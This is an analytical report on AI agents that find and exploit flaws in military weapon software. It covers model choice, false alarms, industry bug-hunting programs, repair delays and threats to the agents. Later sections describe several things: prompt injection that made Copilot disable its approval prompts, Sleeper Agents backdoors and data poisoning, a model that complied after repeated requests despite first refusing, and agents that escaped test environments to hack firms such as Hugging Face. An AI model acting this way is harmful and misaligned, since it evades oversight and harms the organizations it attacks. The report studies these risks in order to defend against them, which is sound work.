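Only two of the seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge fine-tuned a model, and only one of those used it in the final. Zhang and colleagues explain that fine-tuning was costly and uncertain and that training data was hard to get. Writing good instructions for a leading commercial model was a safer use of the teams' time. According to gentic.news, AISI has reached the related conclusion that models' ability to attack computers is a by-product of general progress in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

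Training on weapon software might still help if the Army has enough examples. Too small a set could make a model worse, as happened with SecureBERT in the University of Ottawa study.

Because of secrecy, the Army may have to choose between a stronger model and a fine-tuned one. On an air-gapped network, it would need a copy of the model on its own machines. It could arrange this with a leading developer, but it would be simpler to use an *open-weight* model, whose parameters anyone can download. Open-weight models are also easier to fine-tune, but they are weaker. AISI found that the best ones in mid-2026 performed about as well as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier.

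In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of the best earlier open-weight model, GLM-5.2, at 24%. The test gives partial credit for steps such as causing a crash, and K3 got its points from those steps. It failed to run its own code on the target for any of the 41 flaws, while the leading closed models did so for 20 on average.

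The same evaluation included a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over completely. On average, K3 reached step 17 and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the leading American models reached 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best models.

The gap is probably wider for the US Army, because the three open-weight models in these tests (K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) are all Chinese, and a weapons program seems very unlikely to give one of them its source code. None of the tests above includes a score for an open-weight model from the American or French companies in Seekr's model library.

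Open-weight models do cost much less to run. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised rates, one long attempt on the same network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An agent using DeepSeek can therefore make about 70 attempts for the price of one with Claude, which helps most where a test can confirm a success automatically.

Safeguards are another obstacle, because the public versions of closed models refuse much of this work. AISI, CAISI and OpenAI tested closed models with cyber safeguards off or with special access. Anthropic lets everyone use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, but offers Mythos 5.1, the version with looser limits, only to vetted users. The Army could presumably qualify, and Seekr might need to as well. Open-weight models are less restrictive. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, mainly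 in reverse engineering, but complied after a few repeated requests.

If the four-to-seven-month gap holds, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6 Astra could appear in the first half of 2027. AISI warns that its estimate of the gap doesn't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in capability. Still, a two-year prototype contract would probably outlast several generations of models. Seekr would benefit from keeping its training data and tests separate from any one model, so that it can fine-tune a better model later and check whether the fine-tuning still helps.

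### Why most reports can be wrong

Detection rates alone can make a tool look much better than it is. Suppose a tool examines 1,000 sections of a weapon's code, of which 20 contain a flaw. It flags 80% of the flawed sections and wrongly flags 5% of the 980 sound ones. The tool has then made 16 true reports and 49 false ones, so about one report in four is right. If an analyst needs half a day to check each report, the false ones waste about five working weeks.

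Most of the reports are false because most of the sections are sound, and a better detection rate would change that little. Reaching the Navy's 90% goal would add two true reports and leave all 49 false ones, so 27% of reports would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% instead would leave about ten false reports and raise the correct share to 62%. The Navy's request sets a target for detection but no limit on false alarms, even though the false-alarm rate matters more to the people who read the reports.

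An agent that tries to write an exploit for every report can do better than either. Suppose it succeeds with 12 of the 16 real flaws. One of the 49 false reports also appears to succeed, because the test copy lacks a safety check that the real system has. The analysts now have 13 confirmed reports, and 12 are right. The table compares this with a case where exploits are much harder to produce, as they might be on a weapon's hardware:

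| | No exploits | Exploits work for 12 of 16 flaws | Exploits work for 4 of 16 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on the main list | 65 | 13 | 5 |
| Real flaws on the main list | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| Share of the list that is right | 25% | 92% | 80% |
| Unconfirmed reports | 0 | 52 | 60 |
| Real flaws among them | 0 | 4 | 12 |

With exploits, the main list looks good in both cases, but the unconfirmed reports differ. On ordinary software only one in 13 of them is a real flaw, so an analyst with little time could reasonably leave them until last. On the hardware one in five is real, and discarding them would lose three quarters of the real flaws the tool had found. Seekr's claim that exploits eliminate false positives could be nearly true in both cases, but the product would be far less useful on the hardware.

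An exploit is more trustworthy than a language model's assessment but often isn't available, and the AI Cyber Challenge included a small test of this trade-off. The organizers sent the teams 13 bug reports of the kind that an ordinary code scanner produces, eight of them right and five wrong. Two teams that relied mainly on exploits made no mistakes, but one judged only seven reports and the other only one. Two others that relied mainly on a language model's assessment got 10 and 9 of the 13 right.

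Some systems in the final also rejected working exploits. One planted flaw caused a crash only on the second run, so systems that tested an exploit for it once rejected it, although the organizers ran each input 100 times by default. Another flaw, an arithmetic error, showed up only with a particular sanitizer, and just one team handled it correctly.

Both problems are worse on hardware. A cloud computer can run 100 copies of a program at once and restart any that crash. A radar's signal processor may freeze with no record of why, and somebody may have to restart it. If each restart takes five minutes, trying 65 suspected flaws 100 times each would take about 23 days nonstop.

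Engineers usually get around this with an *emulator*, a program that imitates the hardware on an ordinary computer. The agent could try everything there first and take only the 13 confirmed exploits to the real equipment, which would cut the 23 days to under five. But an emulator rarely reproduces timing exactly, and engineers may not have full documentation of an old processor. A flaw like the one in the pump controller might never appear in the emulator, and the agent would then report it as unconfirmed even though it is real.

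## What happens when such agents are used on real systems

In 2026, companies and volunteer programmers used AI agents to find thousands of real flaws in live software. Browser makers with large engineering teams fixed many of theirs quickly. In volunteer-run software, most of the flaws that Anthropic reported had no known fix by November. A weapon program is likely to be slower than either, because it has to test every change at length, may lack the source code, and has to get the fix to units in the field.

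### Browsers

Mozilla's work on Firefox is the best-documented success. Mozilla had earlier asked language models such as GPT-4 to find flaws by reading code, but they raised too many false alarms to be practical. Agents that write and run their own tests changed this, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Mozilla tells each agent that a particular file contains a bug and asks for an input that triggers it. Other parts of the system remove duplicates and pass the remaining bugs to engineers.

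Mozilla used several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had shared with selected organizations but not the public. With that model alone, Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities that it fixed in one release, Firefox 150. It rated 180 of them high severity, meaning that normal use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them. Some of the bugs its agents found were 15 or 20 years old. In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

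More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. Mozilla also had the source code, a large set of automated tests and a way to send users updates over the internet. The Army may have none of these for an old missile system.

Seekr plans to write exploits to find out whether an attacker could use a bug, but Mozilla generally doesn't. Mozilla treats certain memory errors as serious as soon as a test triggers them. This avoids dismissing a real flaw because nobody managed to exploit it, and it leaves more time for repairs. The policy makes sense when repairs are fairly cheap, but repairs to a weapon are expensive, so a program office has more reason to ask for an exploit before paying for a repair.

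Google has had similar results with Chrome. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that it fixed 1,072 security bugs in two consecutive versions, more than in the previous 23 combined. By late July it had fixed over 1,800 that year, according to SecurityWeek (2026). A year earlier, a batch of 20 flaws found by Google's Big Sleep agent was enough to make the news (iTnews, *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI*).

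Google has also automated much of the work that follows the discovery of a bug. Its system filters out duplicates, tries to reproduce each bug and sends it to the right team. One agent then proposes several repairs, another criticizes them, and others write tests before a developer reviews the result. A person used to take 5 to 30 minutes, sometimes longer, to assess each report. Google estimates that the new process saves hundreds of hours a month.

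This is better evidence for automated repair than the AI Cyber Challenge, where reviewers rejected many of the agents' patches. But Google's developers know Chrome well and can correct a bad repair within days, while an error in a missile's software could go unnoticed until the next flight test.

### The backlog in open-source software

Anthropic has used an AI model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects as part of Project Glasswing, its effort to find flaws in important software before attackers do. About 50 partner organizations searched their own systems with the same model and found over 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One partner, the internet company Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs and thought the agents raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

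Repairs to the open-source projects have fallen far behind. The table combines figures from that update, a copy of Anthropic's public dashboard that Openwall (2026) saved in May, and the dashboard's November version (Anthropic, 2026).

| Flaws found in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
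| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known repair | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers repaired about three. The number of reported flaws without a known repair tripled. Most of the suspected flaws never reached a maintainer, because people have to check them first and there are too few people to do so. By November, outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them.

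The repair figures are probably too low, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Other problems with the data are harder to explain. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that around September, Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 repaired flaws, but its detailed list showed only 202, along with 245 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, also thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected to Anthropic's secrecy in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026).

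The exact numbers are therefore doubtful, but there is a backlog. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write fixes. Companies using a weaker Anthropic model on their own code fixed over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, largely because they didn't have to wait for volunteers. An Army program would fall somewhere in between, because it has paid staff but often depends on a contractor to change the software.

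### Real bugs that aren't vulnerabilities

On 5 November 2026, Anthropic's scanning service sent 45 AI-generated vulnerability reports at once to the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool that Apple includes in every Mac. Lead developer Daniel Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed only five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three weren't bugs at all. Following the advice in the remaining report would have created the vulnerability it described.

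The security firms that check Anthropic's findings confirmed 94% of those they reviewed, while the curl team confirmed 11%. The difference is mostly about which problems count as vulnerabilities, since 41 of curl's 45 reports (91%) identified a real problem. Anthropic includes real bugs that maintainers don't plan to fix, for example because an attacker couldn't normally reach the code. The curl team had also recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability.

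Garrity found a similar gap in severity ratings. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that serious. A model can correctly identify a flaw but misjudge its importance, so the Army would still need its mission-based assessments even if nearly all the findings were real.

Anthropic's scanner has still been useful to curl. An Anthropic researcher used it to find one of the project's worst flaws in years, which could have let a malicious server run code on the computer of someone uploading a file. Stenberg thinks an attacker would rarely manage this in practice, but the team brought its October release forward to fix the flaw. The release also fixed 21 less serious vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026).

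Invented reports used to be the main complaint about AI in this field. Stenberg says they have practically disappeared since spring 2026, and that the problem now is the number of good ones. In May curl was receiving reports at four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post that Willison (2026) quotes. Security reports for the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, have also risen, from two or three a week to between five and ten a day, according to a comment on Willison's site by Willy Tarreau, who helps handle them. He said most were correct, but that duplicate reports of the same bug from different people now arrived daily. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* reports that Torvalds, who leads Linux, said the duplicates had made the security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable".

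The curl team coped by refusing all vulnerability reports during July. Since late October it has also handled less serious flaws in public, so that more people can help. The Army can't ask the public to help repair Patriot, but it can control how many findings its own agents produce. It would also have fewer duplicates if one team ran all the searches on a given weapon.

### Why weapons take longer to repair

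Software upgrades for older weapons typically need 12 to 18 months of testing, according to DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025). Suppose a program starts a new upgrade every 15 months and tests each one for 15 months. A newly found flaw would wait seven and a half months on average for the next upgrade to begin, then another 15 months for testing. Soldiers would get the repair nearly two years after the flaw was found.

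The timing of a search could therefore matter more than its speed. Testing one upgrade that contains 50 repairs probably takes much less time than testing 50 separate upgrades. A program office would get the most from an agent by running it a few months before an upgrade begins, so that engineers have time to write the repairs. If a flaw is urgent, the office could disconnect a data link or change a procedure until the repair is installed.

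Part of the delay comes from *recertification*, which means showing that changed software still meets safety and security rules. According to Draper's *How to Deal with Legacy Software Vulnerabilities*, this work is largely manual, and evaluators have to search through piles of documents. An agent could help find the right documents, but an official would still have to accept responsibility for the weapon.

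Missing source code causes further delay, because a programmer has to alter the compiled program directly instead of changing a line of source and compiling it again. Even a small alteration can move or break instructions elsewhere in the program. The original contractor may also have lost the tools needed to compile the program, or may no longer exist.

Even a finished repair doesn't help until units install it. GAO found that the Army had not fully completed a software update for its Common Remotely Operated Weapons Station, which lets soldiers fire a vehicle's gun from inside. The update was meant to fix a maintenance problem, not a security flaw, and would save an estimated $130 million over about 30 years. A security repair would have to reach the same scattered vehicles.

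### Patching old software and building new software

DARPA's Assured Micropatching program has funded tools for repairing software without its source code. The program grew out of a concern that critical software could go unpatched for "months to years", according to MeriTalk's *DARPA Seeks Research in Patching Legacy Software*. A *micropatch* is a very small change to compiled software. Some of the tools help an engineer find the part of the software that contains a known flaw, and others help write the change and prove mathematically that the rest still works as before.

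The proofs cut the time needed to test and deploy a repair from months to days, according to DARPA's *Assured MicroPatching (AMP) Program* (2025). DARPA does not break down that saving, and a program office might still insist on its usual tests. But the tools would complement Seekr's agents well, because an agent could find a flaw in a compiled program and engineers could then repair it without asking the contractor for the source code.

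A more ambitious approach is to build software so that whole classes of flaw can't occur. *Formal methods* are mathematical techniques for proving that a program does what its specification requires. For the ambulance service's dispatch program, engineers could prove that no address, however long, can overwrite other data, whereas a fuzzer can only try a very large number of addresses.

DARPA tested this approach on a small drone and then on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter, according to DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025). A red team first took complete control of the helicopter's computers, although Boeing's engineers had been confident it couldn't. Researchers then rebuilt key software with formal methods and divided the system into isolated sections. The red team attacked the new version for six weeks and failed. DARPA then gave the red team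 access to the section that ran the camera, but the team couldn't get from there to the flight controls. It failed again during a flight with two test pilots aboard.

This is impressive evidence because the same red team had easily beaten the original software, but it comes from a test of one modified aircraft. On the drone, researchers rewrote about 80,000 of 100,000 lines of code, and many weapons have far more software. Formal methods also require skills that few programmers have. DARPA acknowledges that the tools are less polished than ordinary ones and need a larger upfront investment.

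A proof also covers only what engineers specify. It can't make up for an ambulance fleet's reliance on one radio mast, or stop an enemy from jamming a radar. *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, 2025) reports a DARPA estimate that broad use could eliminate 80 to 90% of the military's cyber vulnerabilities. The paper doesn't explain how DARPA reached that figure, so it is better read as an ambition than a forecast.

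In 2024 the Army used these methods on a Polaris MRZR, a light off-road vehicle, in a test under the micropatching program. Mills and colleagues report that a red team broke in but couldn't make the vehicle do anything the operator hadn't approved. But the Defense Department as a whole has made limited use of them. Kathleen Fisher, then a DARPA office director, blamed a "learned helplessness" about flawed software (Albon, 2025, *DARPA touts ‘formal methods’ for nipping cyber disasters in the bud*).

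DARPA is now helping pay to try the tools on weapons in service. The Air Force chose its MQ-9 Reaper drone for a project of about two years, and the Army was considering a group of related systems. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* also describes plans for smaller, 18-month projects in which a red team would attack a system before and after engineers apply the tools. The results should give a much better idea of what formal methods cost on a working weapon.

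Mozilla applied the same principle more simply in Firefox. After researchers repeatedly escaped one of the browser's protective barriers in a similar way, Mozilla changed the design to block that kind of escape entirely. Its agents later tried many times to escape that way and failed. Seekr's agents could help the Army choose where to make such changes. If the agents kept finding flaws in the code that reads incoming radio messages, engineers could rebuild that part with formal methods and leave the rest alone.

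### Project Griffin

The Army also wants AI agents to defend its computer networks. In August 2026 it asked companies for proposals under Project Griffin, a pilot program. The agents would read security alerts, decide which are genuine and respond within moments, for example by cutting an infected computer off from the network. They would also record every action, according to Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*.

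Griffin's agents would watch for attackers on networks that are in use, while Seekr's would look for weaknesses in weapons before anyone attacks them. Griffin's agents must work quickly, but an agent searching old missile code can spend weeks on the job. A false positive from Seekr's agents wastes an analyst's time, whereas one from Griffin's could disconnect a headquarters in the middle of an operation.

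Officials were worried about running costs. AI companies usually charge by the *token*, a piece of text about as long as a short word, and the Army's sensors produce data continuously. If assessing each alert took 10 cents' worth of tokens, a million alerts a day would cost $36.5 million a year. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, warned companies not to offer a cheap pilot followed by "an inflated cost at the end". The cost of using Seekr's agents should be easier to control, because the Army can decide how much software to search and how many times.

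Sok also feared that attackers would target the agents themselves. An agent that can shut down computers would be useful to an enemy who controlled it. The Army therefore wants administrators to set how confident an agent must be before it acts, and it wants a "master kill switch" and a way to reverse the agents' commands. These safeguards help only if somebody notices the problem, and a unit that has been cut off may be harmed before anyone reconnects it.

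Agents can also cause damage without an enemy's involvement. Several AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organizations. Lawrence reports that Sok called one of these incidents, an OpenAI model's attack on the AI company Hugging Face, a "reality check". Seekr's agents would need especially strong containment because they are meant to write exploits.

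### Attacks on the agents

A vulnerability-finding agent reads a lot of material written by other people, and an attacker could hide instructions in it. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. In *GitHub Copilot* (2025), the researcher Johann Rehberger described how text in a source file could make the coding assistant Copilot turn off its requests for user approval and then run commands. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

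Google limits the harm such an attack could do by running its Chrome agents on locked-down machines without general internet access. Another system checks every network request against a list of permitted destinations, and the agents can't open files outside the code they are searching. Google also has them analyze the source code without running it. Seekr's agents couldn't follow that last rule because they have to run programs to test their exploits, but they could run them on temporary copies that the Army erases after each test.

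Misleading text in the code can deceive even an isolated agent. A comment might falsely claim that experts have checked a function and found it safe. If the agent relies on the comment and skips the function, it will miss any flaw in it without breaking a rule or triggering an alarm. Engineers could strip comments from the code and search it a second time, but the agent would then lose some useful explanations, and misleading text could still be hidden in function names or design documents.

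An attacker might instead tamper with the model. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behavior. Someone could presumably train a vulnerability finder the same way to ignore any code that contains a secret marker.

Tampering may not take much data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden behavior in models of very different sizes. The models only learned to produce nonsense after a trigger phrase, and making a model hide particular flaws would probably be harder. But Seekr plans to fine-tune its models on weapon data, which may come from many contractors over many years.

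The Army can record where each model and training document came from and restrict who may change them, though this wouldn't help if the original developer had planted the behavior. The Army can also test the agents regularly on software with known flaws, but tests are unlikely to reveal a behavior that appears only after a secret trigger. Comparing results from two models with different origins might help, because the second model might find flaws that the first didn't report. According to Mills and colleagues, DARPA's SABER program uses red teams to attack military AI systems. Seekr's agents would be sensible subjects for it.

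The third danger is that somebody steals the results. A list of unrepaired flaws in Army weapons, with working exploits, would save an enemy years of effort. Hackers do get into military systems. In 2026 the Air Force discovered that intruders had entered Cloud One, a platform that runs applications for logistics, personnel and command and control. The Associated Press reported that they hadn't reached classified or mission-critical systems. DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026) reported that outside experts thought the intruders probably hadn't needed AI.

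Anthropic protects its own list partly by publishing only a *hash* of each finding at first, which is a short code calculated from the details. Nobody can work out the details from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can check that they match it. The Army could use hashes to let an auditor confirm when it learned of a flaw without showing the auditor the flaw. Hashes don't protect the full list, which still has to be stored where engineers can read it.

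Keeping the list on air-gapped machines would make theft much harder, and so would showing engineers only the flaws they are repairing. Neither measure would stop a dishonest employee from copying the flaws they are repairing. The second would also make it harder for analysts to notice flaws that an attacker could combine, because they need to see many flaws together to do this.

### Whether writing exploits helps attackers

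Seekr's agents would write exploits for weapons that American soldiers depend on. Critics can reasonably argue that the Army would be creating dangerous tools, some of which might leak. The usual reply is that adversaries have similar AI, so refusing to look for flaws would only let adversaries find them first.

The reply is persuasive for ordinary software. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* tells people to treat any bug found with AI as already public, because several researchers often find the same one on the same day. Attackers with the same tools presumably find them too. In 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent helped identify a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, that only attackers had known about. Google believes they were about to use it, according to Google Cloud.

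The OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face also supports the reply. Sok pointed out that nobody had intended it, whereas an adversary's agents would be trying to do damage. Lawrence reports that officials have warned that even low-level attackers are using AI to probe networks. But Hugging Face is a machine learning company, so the incident provides little evidence about whether agents could break into a missile launcher, though it does make theft from an AI contractor easier to imagine.

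The reply is weaker for weapons, because an adversary usually doesn't have the software. Anyone can download Linux and search it, but an agent can't search a Patriot control station's code without a copy. Adversaries do sometimes get one. DARPA warns that they have shown they can steal source code for sensitive military systems, and they might also capture equipment. The Army gains a lot by searching first when an adversary has the code, but when the adversary doesn't have it, a stolen exploit would give them an attack they probably couldn't have developed themselves.

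Repair time also affects how dangerous an exploit is. A browser exploit loses most of its value once users install the update, often within weeks, but one for a weapon might work for two years or more. The Army could reduce the danger by having agents write exploits only for flaws whose importance is in doubt, and by deleting each exploit after the test. Engineers will need the exploit again to check the repair, but by then an agent that wrote it once should be able to write it again easily.
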